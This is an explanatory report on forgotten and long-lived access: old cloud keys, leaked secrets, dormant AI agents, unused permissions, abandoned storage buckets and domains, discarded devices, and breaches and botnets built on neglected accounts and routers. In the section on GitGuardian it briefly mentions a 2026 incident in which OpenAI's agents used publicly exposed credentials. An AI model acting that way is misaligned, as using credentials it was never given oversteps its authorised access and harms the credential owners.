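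A vendor with access to a customer's cloud account can typically see each key's creation date, last use and permissions. But it sees only what the customer has connected. If an engineer opened a cloud account on a company card and told nobody, that account won't appear in the vendor's data.

Like TSO Logic's customers, these companies chose to pay for monitoring, so they are not a random sample, and their data could overstate or understate the problem. The vendor sells a fix for the problems it counts, so it has a reason to publish the measure that looks worst. Its customers also change from year to year, which can shift a percentage even if no company changes its practices.

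### Keys more than three years old

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), published in November, covers thousands of organisations that use AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. It reports the share of accounts whose oldest working key is more than three years old.

| Cloud | Accounts counted | Earlier share | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Users with at least one active access key | 20% (2023) | 30% |
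| Google Cloud | Enabled service accounts with at least one active key, except those Google manages | About 17% (2023) | 29% |
| Microsoft Entra ID, the identity service used with Azure | Registered applications with an active password credential | About 17% (2024) | About 13% |

An AWS "user" here can be a person or a program. The second column matters because the calculation leaves out users with no active key. The 30% is therefore a share of the AWS users who still have a long-lived key, and the figure for all users must be lower.

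Because of this denominator, the share of users with old keys can also rise when a company improves its security. Suppose a company has 1,000 users with active keys, and 200 of them have keys over three years old. The company moves 400 of its newer programs to credentials that expire automatically and deletes their keys. That leaves 600 users with keys, 200 of them with old ones, so the share rises from 20% to 33% even though no more keys have been forgotten. Something like this may be happening on AWS, where 54% of the organisations that release software through the service GitHub Actions now do so entirely without long-lived keys, up from 37% in 2024. Datadog publishes percentages but not counts, so readers can't tell how much of the rise comes from keys getting old and how much from newer keys being deleted.

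Some of the increase may also be simply because customers have been in the cloud for longer. A company that opened its first cloud account in 2021 could not have had a three-year-old key until 2024.

Other figures in the two editions suggest that the oldest keys are the ones that stay. In 2026, 43% of AWS users with a key had one created within the past year. Datadog considers only each user's oldest key, so the other 57% must have a key more than a year old. That is slightly below the 60% it reported in 2024, but more than half of those users now have a key over three years old. The same calculation gives a fall from 62% to 59% for Google Cloud and from 46% to 34% for Microsoft. Datadog doesn't explain why Microsoft's figures improved.

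Disuse is better evidence than age that a key is stale. The imaginary retailer's reporting key would have counted as old after three years whether or not the managers still opened the reports. The 2024 edition found that over half of the AWS users with a key older than a year, or more than 30% of all AWS users with an active key, had credentials that had not been used for 90 days. Datadog thought such credentials "could trivially be removed", which is too confident, since a key used only for year-end accounts would also sit unused for 90 days. The 2026 edition again describes long-lived keys as unused but gives no new figure.

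Companies are also creating new long-lived keys for AI services. Nearly half of the organisations that use Google's Gemini models through the cloud have such keys, as do 17% of those using Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock. Microsoft's service generates long-lived keys by default when a customer sets it up, and 97% of Azure organisations leave that setting unchanged. Nobody asked for these default keys, so some may never have had anyone responsible for them.

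### Leaked credentials that still work

GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked credentials, which it calls secrets. Its main statistics come from monitoring public code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, so they avoid the bias of a customer sample. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before.

That total counts every published credential, even if its owner revoked it within an hour. A raw count can also include many credentials that don't work. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools and data. It confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked at the time. The number that worked was probably higher, because many kinds of credential have no automatic check.

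GitGuardian also re-tested a set of credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026. Each success shows that a particular credential stayed usable for years after it became public, which a count of new leaks can't show. The report doesn't state how many credentials were in the set.

GitGuardian also retested credentials from later years, according to its summary page. Of the working credentials it found in 2023, 66% still worked, as did 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. If owners behave alike from year to year, they do most of their revoking early, with 23% of credentials revoked within about a year and only another 13 percentage points over the next three. The 2022 set fits this pattern, since fewer than one in ten of the credentials still working in January 2025 stopped working over the following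 year.

Owners may well have known about the leaks, because GitGuardian automatically emails the person who published a secret. It sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025. It also wrote to 600 organisations after a study with Google of a million leaked private keys, some of which belonged to the certificates that prove a website's identity. Fewer than 10% replied. Certificates, however, expire. About half of the leaked keys that matched a trusted certificate had a valid one when they leaked, but only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid by September 2025, and the issuing authorities then revoked them.

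Taking down the exposed copy of a credential doesn't disable the credential. GitGuardian found 80,000 credentials on organisations' own code and software-image servers that were open to the internet by mistake, and 10,000 of them worked. Within weeks, about 18% of the image servers had become inaccessible, but in several cases the credentials found on them still worked.

Publicity about the 64% figure tends to omit its limits. In one heading of its report, GitGuardian says that 64% of secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid, but the figure covers only secrets that the company could check and that worked in the first place. Using its risk models, GitGuardian rates about 10% of working credentials as low-impact, for instance because they open only a test system. Public GitHub also includes students and hobbyists, so the figure isn't a rate for companies.

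A leaked credential isn't necessarily stale. In The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), GitGuardian says revocation is slow because security staff can't tell which services will fail if they revoke a key. If that is right, many of the credentials that are still valid are also still in use. The re-test is strong evidence that exposed access lasts for years, but it doesn't measure how much of that access anyone still needs.

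GitGuardian's marketing is less precise than its research. In an article about the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used publicly exposed credentials, the company states that 60.4% of identities held long-lived secrets. In its report, however, long-lived secrets made up 60.4% of the problems its software flagged for customers. That figure could be correct even if far fewer than 60.4% of identities held such secrets, for example if the software flagged problems with only a tenth of a customer's accounts.

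### AI agents that have stopped running

An AI agent can itself become a forgotten asset. Over 12 weeks in 2026, the security company Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180. These idle agents still had their credentials and connections to company systems.

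Arrakis judged dormancy by each agent's last recorded run. The study lasted twelve weeks, or 84 days, so the 180-day figure must rely on run dates from before it began. Some agents run only quarterly, and a healthy one will spend about a third of its time past the 60-day mark. The 32% of agents that had last run between 60 and 180 days earlier could include many of these. The 44% that had not run for 180 days is a better estimate of abandonment, and its threshold is close to the six months that Koomey and Taylor used for comatose servers. The press release, which Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026) reproduces, puts the 76% figure in its headline and omits the 60-day threshold.

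Some dormant agents were probably trials. Building an agent can take an afternoon, so a company may have dozens that someone tried once and never deleted. They are therefore less of a loss to the business than idle servers, but an agent built for a demonstration can have the same access to customer files as one in daily use.

Unlike the server studies, this one also looked at whether outsiders could reach the idle systems. About a quarter of the dormant agents, or roughly 19 of every 100 agents in the study, would still start when a message arrived from outside the organisation, without checking who had sent it. Across all the agents, dormant or not, 22.9% had some kind of unsecured trigger, so disuse does not seem to have made agents harder to start. An agent started this way acts with whatever credentials it has stored.

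The other exposures are harder to interpret. Seventy percent of the agents were connected to at least one service that Arrakis classed as sensitive, a broad class that includes marketing platforms. Nineteen percent had keys or tokens in their settings that never expire. Pogorelec doesn't mention any test, like GitGuardian's re-test, of whether the dormant agents' credentials still worked. A connection can remain in an agent's settings after the service has stopped accepting it.

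Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, said that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". The published figures measure activity and access, not ownership. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers his claim some support, since only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring AI agents. Token Security, which sells security for agents, commissioned the survey.

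### Permissions that nobody uses

Several vendors have compared the permissions that accounts hold with the ones they use. The largest recent study, by the software companies Oso and Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days.

The study counts a permission as used if the worker exercised it even once, so someone who may read 1,000 documents and opens one counts as having fully used the read permission. The study also measured use of the records themselves and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive data they could access.

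The study uses 96% for both unused permissions and inactive workers. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, and that those workers used 17% of their permissions. If permissions were spread evenly across workers, overall use in such an application would be about 0.7%, well below the 4% the title implies. The two results may come from different ways of averaging across applications, but neither company explains how they fit together.

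The two figures also describe different faults. If a worker never opens an application, the company could probably close the account. If a worker opens it daily but uses 17% of the permissions, the access is too broad, and someone has to work out which permissions to remove. The second figure is more relevant to an AI agent that works through an employee's account, because people will mostly connect agents to applications they use. In those applications, the employee would not have used 83% of the permissions in the past three months.

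Oso says that, to its knowledge, this is the first research on how permissions are used in production. But Microsoft (2021) had already found, from risk assessments at more than 150 organisations, that over 90% of identities (accounts for people or software) used less than 5% of their permissions. In 2023, Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that identities used 1% of their permissions. It also classed more than 80% of software identities as inactive, double the share in 2021. Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* attributes the problem to staff who copy an existing broad role because that is quicker than writing a narrow one.

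These percentages partly reflect how finely each system divides its permissions. Microsoft counted more than 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms. An administrator who held all of them would need to use more than 400 to reach 1%, and few jobs involve that many kinds of action. One sensible but broad grant can therefore produce a low usage rate. The vendors' shared finding that most permissions go unused is believable, but the difference between 92% and 99% means very little.

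The kind of access that unused permissions give matters more than their number. In the Oso and Cyera study, 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data, and 13% could reach regulated data such as health or financial records. Cyera looked separately at Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, and found that most organisations gave administrator rights to about 5% of users, but several gave them to nearly 30%.

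Oso acknowledges that its sample consists of companies that already invest in access-management tools, so other companies may be worse. Both firms warn that an agent would use all the access an employee leaves unused, but they measured only people. Oso calls its scenario of an agent reading every reachable record within seconds an illustration and "not a direct finding".

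## Experiments in which researchers took over abandoned resources

Companies and their vendors can count old keys, but the counts don't show what a stranger would gain by taking over something a company has given up. Several research teams have studied this using abandoned storage, domain names and apps, as well as used equipment.

After an owner gives up a resource, other systems may continue to trust it. A web name or storage space can pass to a new owner while old software that nobody has updated keeps sending requests to it. In The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*, Benjamin Harris, chief executive of the security company watchTowr, compares this to buying a house and receiving the previous owners' mail. Researchers who rented cloud machines for *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) accidentally received some traffic meant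 for earlier tenants of the same network addresses.

The less often a system checks who controls a web name, the longer it can trust the wrong person. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) compared systems that treat control of a web name as proof of identity. Maven Central, a public library of Java software components, checks once, when a developer registers, and then lets them publish under a matching name indefinitely. For 15% of these registrations, the web name had since expired or changed hands. The share was 24% for one method of linking web names to cryptocurrency wallets, which also checks only once. A newer method checks at every use, so its links cannot go stale. Website certificates fall in between because they expire. Only 2.7% of those for newly created names had outlived the ownership they certified.

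Thottungal Valapu and colleagues also found 214 Maven registrations with publishing activity after someone had re-registered the domain name. The publisher could have been an attacker, a legitimate buyer, or the original developer.

### Eight million requests to abandoned storage

Amazon's S3 service keeps files in containers called buckets. Until March 2026, every bucket name had to be unique among all Amazon's customers. When a customer deleted a bucket, anyone else could create one with the same name, and links to the old bucket would then lead to the new one. From November 2024, watchTowr created buckets with about 150 names that government bodies, large companies, technology firms and open-source projects had once used. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later, We Made The SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack Look Amateur*, published in 2025, reports that the buckets received more than eight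 million requests in two months. According to Lyons, a reporter for The Register, the work cost $420.85, including keeping and searching the logs, which is less than $3 per bucket.

watchTowr did not supply the requested files. It recorded what each request was for and which network address it came from. The requests were for software updates, complete programs, images of virtual machines, scripts for websites, templates for setting up cloud systems, and settings for the appliances that let staff connect to a company network from outside. The addresses belonged to government networks in the United States, the United Kingdom, Poland, Australia and several other countries, and to military networks, banks, universities, a payment card company and security firms.

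An address usually identifies only a network, so a request from a university could come from a laboratory server or a student's laptop. watchTowr acknowledges that it could almost never confirm who sent a request. The total number of requests also does not show how many machines were involved, because one program can repeat the same request many times a day. For example, more than a million requests were for a single type of file, which programmers' tools fetch when they assemble software from ready-made parts, and watchTowr attributes these requests to hundreds of servers.

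Nearly 3,000 addresses still requested files for Houseparty, a social network app that stopped working in 2021. Another bucket was receiving requests for a programming tool nine years after the tool's makers removed the bucket from their instructions in March 2015. A 2012 security notice on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, linked to a fix in an abandoned bucket. CISA removed the link when watchTowr reported it.

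### What the requests could have led to

A hostile owner could have answered these requests with malicious files, but the damage would have depended on what the software did with them. Linux machines running one company's antivirus program kept requesting updates from an abandoned bucket. Their update tools would have rejected a forgery because they check each package for a digital signature, a code that only the real publisher can produce. Thousands of Macs were only partly protected. Their updater would also have rejected a program signed by the wrong developer, but it would have displayed an unsigned notice that might have persuaded a user to install something by hand.

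Other requests had less protection. watchTowr found a published script that downloaded a program from one of the buckets and built it into a tool for managing virtual machines without checking the file. It also saw many requests that appeared to come from newly started remote-access appliances fetching their settings. This may be the most serious finding, because whoever controls those settings controls the appliance. But watchTowr inferred the purpose of the requests from their names and format. It could not find the part of the appliance's software that produced them, and the manufacturer did not explain them.

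A few requests may have been less dangerous than watchTowr suggests. It treats requests for virtual machine images as evidence that people were building machines from them. In the example it prints, the requesting program identifies itself as a "box verifier", so it may only have been checking that the file existed.

The study shows that many systems still relied on abandoned buckets and that a stranger could take the buckets over cheaply. It doesn't show how many machines would have run a malicious file, which watchTowr could not have tested without breaking into them. The company argues that its access could have led to a bigger attack than SolarWinds, the 2020 case in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates. That is possible, but the request count alone can't establish it. The results also don't show how common the problem is among abandoned buckets, because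 watchTowr looked for organisations with many users and registered names that seemed interesting.

Returning the buckets was harder than acquiring them. watchTowr could not release the names after publishing its research because someone else could have claimed them. It returned a few buckets to manufacturers it already dealt with, but for most it could not be sure of reaching the right person at the former owner. It transferred the rest to Amazon, which blocked anyone from re-creating them.

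The company had run similar experiments before. According to SecurityWeek's *Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets Could Have Enabled Attacks Against Governments, Big Firms*, it had registered expired domain names and other abandoned infrastructure that more than 4,000 backdoors still relied on. A backdoor is a hidden program that lets an intruder return to a hacked machine, so the infrastructure had been abandoned by intruders.

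### Hijacks by real attackers

A team in Germany had already looked for attackers taking over abandoned cloud resources. Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024, *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*) spent three years, starting in 2020, monitoring web names that pointed to resources on 12 cloud platforms. The names belonged to governments, universities, large companies and popular websites, and their number grew from 1.5 million to 3.1 million. The team regularly compared copies of the sites and looked for the same out-of-place content on sites with different owners.

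It found 20,904 hijacks, in which an attacker had used a dangling record to put malicious content under someone else's name. They affected 17,698 names, or about 0.6% of the final list. Most names on the list presumably pointed to resources that their owners still controlled, so attackers must have taken over a higher share of the dangling records. The owners of the hijacked names included 31% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. One organisation had more than 100 names hijacked.

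The attackers mostly wanted to advertise. About 75% of the pages the team collected contained search spam, much of it for gambling sites. Search engines rank a page higher if it belongs to an old and respected web name, so a gambling site gets more visitors if a forgotten part of a company's or university's website links to it. The researchers found almost no malware, but with a partner organisation they found 83 stolen login cookies linked to three hijacked names. Login cookies are small files that keep a user logged in to a website. More than a third of the hijacks lasted over 65 days.

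The low malware count may not represent all hijacks. Searching for repeated content is a good way to find attackers who put the same gambling pages on hundreds of sites, but it could easily miss one who took over a single name and copied the company's real page. The 20,904 hijacks are therefore best read as a minimum, made up mostly of bulk abuse. The estimate of 1,800 separate attacking operations is less certain, because most of the groups it counts contain only one or two phone numbers, accounts or addresses that the team could not connect to any others.

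Unlike watchTowr's study, this one provides evidence of real abuse. At least 2,227 of the hijacks involved S3 buckets that had once held websites, so criminals were already claiming abandoned bucket names, though mostly for spam. However, Frieß and colleagues examined web pages, so their data would not have included an attacker who sent malicious updates from a bucket that only old software still contacted. Neither study therefore shows whether anyone has attacked the kind of software that sent watchTowr its most worrying requests.

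The team found no hijacks on platforms where the provider assigns each resource a random name or address. Attackers could in principle take over such resources, but it would take many attempts, and they evidently had easier targets. The team recommends that cloud companies hide the names customers choose or stop other customers from claiming recently released ones.

### Amazon's reserved bucket names

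watchTowr went further and asked Amazon to stop anyone from registering a bucket name that another customer had used before. Harris said this would eliminate the problem on S3, though he acknowledged that it might make it harder to move buckets between accounts. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replied that its services were working as expected and that the cause was customers deleting buckets that other companies' software still referred to. In its statement to SecurityWeek, AWS also pointed to a feature it had introduced in 2020 that lets a program check who owns a bucket before using it. That helps only if the program's developers have added the check, which they are unlikely to do for software they have abandoned.

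AWS offered a partial solution on 12 March 2026, when *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) announced that customers could create buckets with names reserved for their own account. If a customer later deletes such a bucket, no other account can claim its name. The option costs nothing extra and was available in 37 AWS regions at launch. A company's security staff can require it for all new buckets.

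The change doesn't affect existing buckets, which cannot be renamed. A customer who wants a reserved name has to create a new bucket, copy the files and update everything that refers to the old one. AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* warns that if the customer then deletes the old bucket, another account can still take its name, and says the safest approach is to keep the old bucket indefinitely, even if it is empty.

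This advice is sensible, but someone has to remember to keep the idle buckets. An employee tidying up the account later could see an empty bucket with no recent activity and delete it, which would release the name. Names that customers released before the new option existed also remain open to takeover, unless Amazon has blocked them as it did watchTowr's.

### Abandoned apps for connected devices

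In the watchTowr study, researchers saw the requests that arrived at abandoned buckets. Kang, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *When Apps Outlive Vendors*, instead examined software that may still be sending such requests. They analysed 61,500 Android apps that a computer model had classed as companions for connected devices, such as cameras and smart plugs. As of March 2025, all had either disappeared from Google's app store or gone about two years without an update. The researchers examined the code without running the apps and did not take over any web names.

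The researchers wanted to know how many apps still contacted domain names that had changed hands. Because ownership records were expensive, they checked only 1,000 of the 168,718 names they had extracted. Records existed for 737 of those, and privacy rules hid the owner's details in about two-thirds. Of the remaining 250 or so, 5.6%, or about 14, had changed owner. Those names appeared in 2,154 apps, or 3.5% of the total. Checking all the names would almost certainly reveal more such apps. But not every change of owner is a danger, since some happen because one company buys another.

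The study also traced where apps send sensitive data such as a phone's identity or location. It reports that 40.8% of the destinations were at risk in abandoned apps, compared with 0.4% in 500 actively maintained ones. The 40.8% figure doesn't match the paper's counts, which give 538 of 1,089 destinations, or 49%.

"At risk" is a broad category, though. It covers names that have changed owner, names that no longer respond, and names on blocklists, many of which are listed for advertising or tracking. A name that doesn't respond may still belong to its original owner, and then a stranger can't register it. These percentages are of destinations, not apps. The researchers found that 1,444 apps, or 2.3%, sent data to an at-risk destination.

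The active apps were also among the most popular, so their makers may have had more money and staff. But the 1,000 most-installed abandoned apps did no better than the other abandoned apps, and 3% of them sent data to at-risk destinations. This suggests that abandonment itself explains part of the gap.

The paper's most prominent figure, that 73.6% of the apps have security risks, has much weaker support. It depends mainly on matching the software components in each app to public lists of known flaws. When Kang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 52.5% of the matches were wrong. The same method also flagged 69.8% of the active apps, so the figure is weak evidence about abandonment. In a separate check, a third of the apps classed as device companions were something else, such as apps that merely used the word "sensor".

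### Second-hand routers, medical pumps and drives

A company that sells or discards a device can give the new owner the credentials stored on it. The security company ESET (2023) discovered this when it bought a few used routers for a test network and they still held the previous owners' settings. It then bought more, for a total of 18. ESET counted these as 16 because one did not work and two were a matched pair, which it treated as one.

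Nine of the 16 routers still held company data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Recycled Network Devices Exposing Corporate Secrets* reports that each contained credentials for a private network connection or scrambled copies of administrator passwords, along with enough information to identify the former owner. SecurityWeek reports that the former owners included a technology company and a telecoms firm, each with more than 10,000 employees, and that only five of the routers had been properly wiped.

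Used medical equipment can also retain network credentials. Rapid7's *Medical Health Care Organizations Highly Vulnerable Due to Improper De-acquisition Processes* describes tests on 13 used infusion pumps, the bedside machines that deliver fluids and medicines. At least eight held login data for the former owner's wireless network. If the hospital's other pumps use the same login, the exposed credential is still in use.

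Older studies of used drives had much larger samples. The data-erasure software company Blancco and the data-recovery company Ontrack bought 159 drives on eBay in 2018. Dark Reading's *Sensitive Data Lingers on Used Storage Drives Sold Online* (2019) reports that about four in ten contained sensitive information, some of it internal company documents. According to Resource Recycling (2019), most sellers had tried to remove their data by formatting the drive, which can leave files recoverable. An earlier Blancco study, described in ITPro's *Two-thirds of used disc drives on Craigslist and eBay contain sensitive data*, covered 200 drives.

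| Study | Sample | Equipment that still held data |
|---|---|---|
| ESET, 2023 | 16 routers | 9 held company credentials or scrambled passwords |
| Rapid7, 2023 | 13 infusion pumps | At least 8 held wireless login data |
| Blancco and Ontrack, 2019 | 159 drives | About 40% held sensitive data, and 15% held personal data |
| Blancco, 2016 | 200 drives | 67% held personal data, and 11% held sensitive company data |

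The router and pump studies are more relevant here because the researchers looked for credentials, but their samples are tiny. Even if ESET had chosen its routers at random, finding data on nine of 16 would be consistent with a true share from about a third to three-quarters. The drive studies are more precise but provide little evidence about access to company systems. In its 2018 purchase, Blancco also left out drives wiped with its own software, which probably made the result look worse and served its commercial interests.

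ESET describes what a buyer could do with the credentials but doesn't mention testing whether they still worked. A company that changed its passwords when it replaced its router would have faced little risk from the old ones. ESET also cites an average price of about $2,800 for stolen access to a company network, much more than a used router costs, but gives no example of a criminal buying a router to get that access.

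When ESET tried to warn the former owners, some were receptive and others ignored repeated messages. A few confirmed that they had given the routers to outside firms for secure wiping or destruction. These former owners could have checked their own disposal records and found nothing wrong.

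## How human attackers have used forgotten accounts and devices

ESET found company credentials on discarded routers but gave no example of a criminal using them. However, break-ins through leftover accounts and passwords are well documented, and police have taken down networks of hijacked routers that no longer received security fixes. Four notable break-ins were at the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, at Microsoft, at a US state agency and at customers of the cloud database company Snowflake.

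### Colonial Pipeline's old remote-access profile

Colonial Pipeline supplies petrol, diesel and jet fuel to the eastern United States. In 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide entered the company's computers through an old profile on its virtual private network (VPN), which gives staff an encrypted connection to the internal network from outside. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that this "legacy" profile was not supposed to be in use, Dark Reading reported. The word suggests that the profile had existed for some time but doesn't indicate how long.

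The profile's password was strong, in Blount's words "not a Colonial123-type password". But it was the only check, because the profile lacked multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. A strong password is hard to guess but gives no protection once someone has a copy, and a month after the attack Colonial still did not know how the attackers had obtained the password.

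Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned* dates the attackers' entry into Colonial Pipeline to 29 April. The company found out in May, when the attackers used ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, the attackers had entered the company's IT systems, and a Colonial supervisor then halted the pipeline to keep the malware from spreading to the separate network that controls it.

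Much of the eastern United States ran short of fuel. Fortune (2021) reported that Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, most of which the Justice Department later recovered. Blount expected that restoring every system could take months. The shortages reflect Colonial's fear of what the attackers might reach as much as the access the old profile had given them.

### Microsoft's test account

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group sponsored by the Russian government, had read some of the company's internal email. The group got in by guessing the password to an account in an old part of Microsoft's cloud that was set aside for testing (Microsoft, 2024). The account had no multifactor authentication.

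Valence's *The Latest Microsoft Midnight Blizzard Breach is a Wakeup Call* (2024) reports that the attackers also used a legacy application, which evidently had permissions beyond Microsoft's test area. They read and downloaded emails and attached documents belonging to senior leaders and to staff in the cybersecurity and legal teams.

Microsoft noticed the theft while reviewing activity in Exchange Web Services, which lets programs read company mail, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Explains Recent Hack in More Detail, Offers Advice to Customers*. Staff therefore detected the intruders in the mail system rather than at the neglected account they had used to get in.

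The account was dangerous because of a chain of permissions that an auditor could see only by following it from one system to the next. Anyone ranking Microsoft's old accounts by how important their purpose was would have put this one near the bottom. The company's earlier Scream Test would not have found it either, because that exercise looked for unused machines.

### A former employee's account at a state agency

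The government audits found very little misuse of departed staff's accounts, but in February 2024 CISA (2024) reported a clear case. An intruder had entered the network of an unnamed state government organisation with the credentials of a former network administrator. SecurityWeek's *Ex-Employee's Admin Credentials Used in US Gov Agency Hack* notes that the organisation had failed to remove the account.

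The former employee's account gave the intruder access to an internal VPN. OODA Loop reports that the intruder then found more credentials on a server where staff shared documents, and used them to gain administrator rights over the organisation's in-house and cloud directories. These directories hold accounts and their permissions. A list of the former employee's permissions would have understated the danger, because the account also gave the intruder a way to reach credentials that other people had stored carelessly.

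The former employee's password had leaked in an unrelated breach and was publicly available. The intruder relied on both the leaked password and the organisation's failure to close the account. Closing it on the employee's last day would have made the password useless. CISA's *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee* puts removing unneeded accounts first in its list of urgent actions, ahead of multifactor authentication.

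Paganini (2024), in *U.S. CISA*, reports that government experts investigated after the organisation's documents appeared on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who runs and visits its sites. The theft became known because the thief advertised it, so audits that find no sign of misuse may still have overlooked some.

### Old passwords at Snowflake's customers

In 2024, a criminal group used stolen passwords to log in to databases belonging to customers of Snowflake, a company that rents out cloud databases. The security company Mandiant, which investigated, traced most of the passwords to infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from an infected computer. SecurityWeek reported that some of the infected computers belonged to contractors who also used them for personal activities.

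Some of the stolen credentials dated from November 2020, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so they still worked almost three and a half years later. Mandiant also found passwords that customers had not changed for as long as four years, though a password may already be old when it is stolen. About 80% of the accounts had a previously exposed credential, so in most cases there was an exposure for the customer to find.

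The passwords gave the attackers access to whatever the customer kept in its database. The campaign began by 14 April 2024, according to TechTarget, and Snowflake said it first became aware of it on 23 May, at least 39 days later. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that their data might have been exposed. The attackers demanded money from their victims and offered stolen data for sale. The Cloud Security Alliance says they made more than $2 million.

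Customers were paying to store data in these Snowflake accounts, and many must have been in regular use, so the accounts were probably not forgotten. The customers had neglected the passwords, which makes this a case of exposed, long-lived credentials rather than stale access. GitGuardian's re-tests show that leaked credentials often work for years, and criminals tried such credentials in bulk in the Snowflake attacks.

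### Routers that no longer get security fixes

Attackers have used neglected devices on a much larger scale than any of these accounts. A router, the box that connects a home or office to the internet, can run for years after its maker stops issuing security fixes, and its owner has no obvious reason to replace it. Someone who hijacks it can use it as a proxy, sending traffic through it that then seems to come from the owner's address. The owner's connection keeps working, and the people harmed are usually strangers to the owner.

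A botnet is a group of hijacked devices under one operator's control. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (UK NCSC, 2026) describes how hackers linked to China have moved from buying individual servers to running large botnets of routers and similar equipment. These botnets cost little, and their operators can deny any connection with them.

The KV Botnet is the clearest example of attackers using unsupported devices. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, used it to conceal break-ins at American communications, energy, transport and water systems. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the "vast majority" of its routers were Cisco and NetGear models that were vulnerable because their makers no longer supported them.

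In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI remotely deleted malware from infected routers in the United States and blocked contact with the devices that controlled them. Restarting a router removed the block and left it open to reinfection, so the Justice Department urged owners to replace the hardware. The FBI didn't have contact details for every owner and had to ask internet providers to notify the others.

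Criminals also sell access to old routers. In May 2025, American prosecutors charged three Russians and a Kazakhstani with running two such services, Anyproxy and 5socks, whose customers paid between $9.95 and $110 a month. The services mainly targeted routers that manufacturers no longer supported, according to an FBI alert described by The Record. The Justice Department's *Botnet Dismantled in International Operation, Russian and Kazakhstani Administrators Indicted* says the four are believed to have taken in more than $46 million, though a court has yet to test the charges. The 5socks website carried the slogan "Working since 2004!", but this doesn't show when any particular router was infected.

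SocksEscort, a proxy service that police in several countries shut down in March 2026, ran on neglected routers infected with malware. The FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026) says that some were past the end of support and that others lacked fixes their makers had already issued, since many routers don't install fixes automatically. On some models, the malware also disabled the update function, so owners could no longer install a fix. SocksEscort's customers used the routers for advertising fraud, banking fraud and romance scams, among other things.

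Russian military intelligence hackers hijacked TP-Link routers and changed their settings to send selected users to imitations of real services. They collected passwords, login tokens and emails, and were looking for people in the military, government and critical infrastructure. The Justice Department announced in April 2026 that the FBI had reset the affected routers in the United States. The department's first advice to owners was to replace models that manufacturers no longer support, but it did not say what share of the hijacked routers were unsupported.

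### Larger botnets of newer devices

The largest proxy networks that investigators broke up in 2026 did not depend on forgotten equipment. In July, the FBI seized hundreds of domain names belonging to NetNut, a proxy service that security companies had linked to the Popa botnet. NetNut distributed software that turned smart TVs and streaming boxes into proxies, with little or no consent from their owners (Krebs, 2026, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*).

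On 2 November, Google announced that it and its partners had dismantled a botnet called XCPE, made up of TV boxes that already contained malware when people bought them, so even careful owners had infected boxes. Google blamed the manufacturer. The operation probably also cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other hijacked systems, including healthcare devices and karaoke machines, according to *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026).

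Another large network, Raptor Train, included routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* attributes it to hackers working for a Beijing company, Integrity Technology Group. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecoms company Lumen, began tracking it in 2023.

| Network | Published count | How attackers got the devices | Source |
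|---|---|---|---|
| KV Botnet | Hundreds of US routers | Mostly through routers past the end of support | Justice Department |
| Anyproxy and 5socks | More than 7,000 proxies advertised | Mainly through routers past the end of support | Justice Department, The Record |
| SocksEscort | About 369,000 devices since 2020 | Through known flaws in both unsupported and unpatched devices | FBI |
| Russian military intelligence | Thousands of routers since at least 2024 | Through known flaws | Justice Department |
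| Raptor Train | More than 200,000 devices in all, over 60,000 at its peak | Through flaws in many kinds of device | Black Lotus Labs, NCSC |
| Popa | At least two million devices | Through software distributed for home devices | Krebs |
| XCPE | More than 1.3 million TV boxes | Through malware present at sale | Krebs |

These counts are not comparable. Raptor Train had about 60,000 active devices in June 2023, its busiest month, less than a third of the total it gathered over more than four years. The SocksEscort figure is also a running total, so fewer routers, perhaps far fewer, must have been on sale on any given day. The KV count covers only the American routers in the court case, while Black Lotus Labs describes the whole network as thousands of devices.

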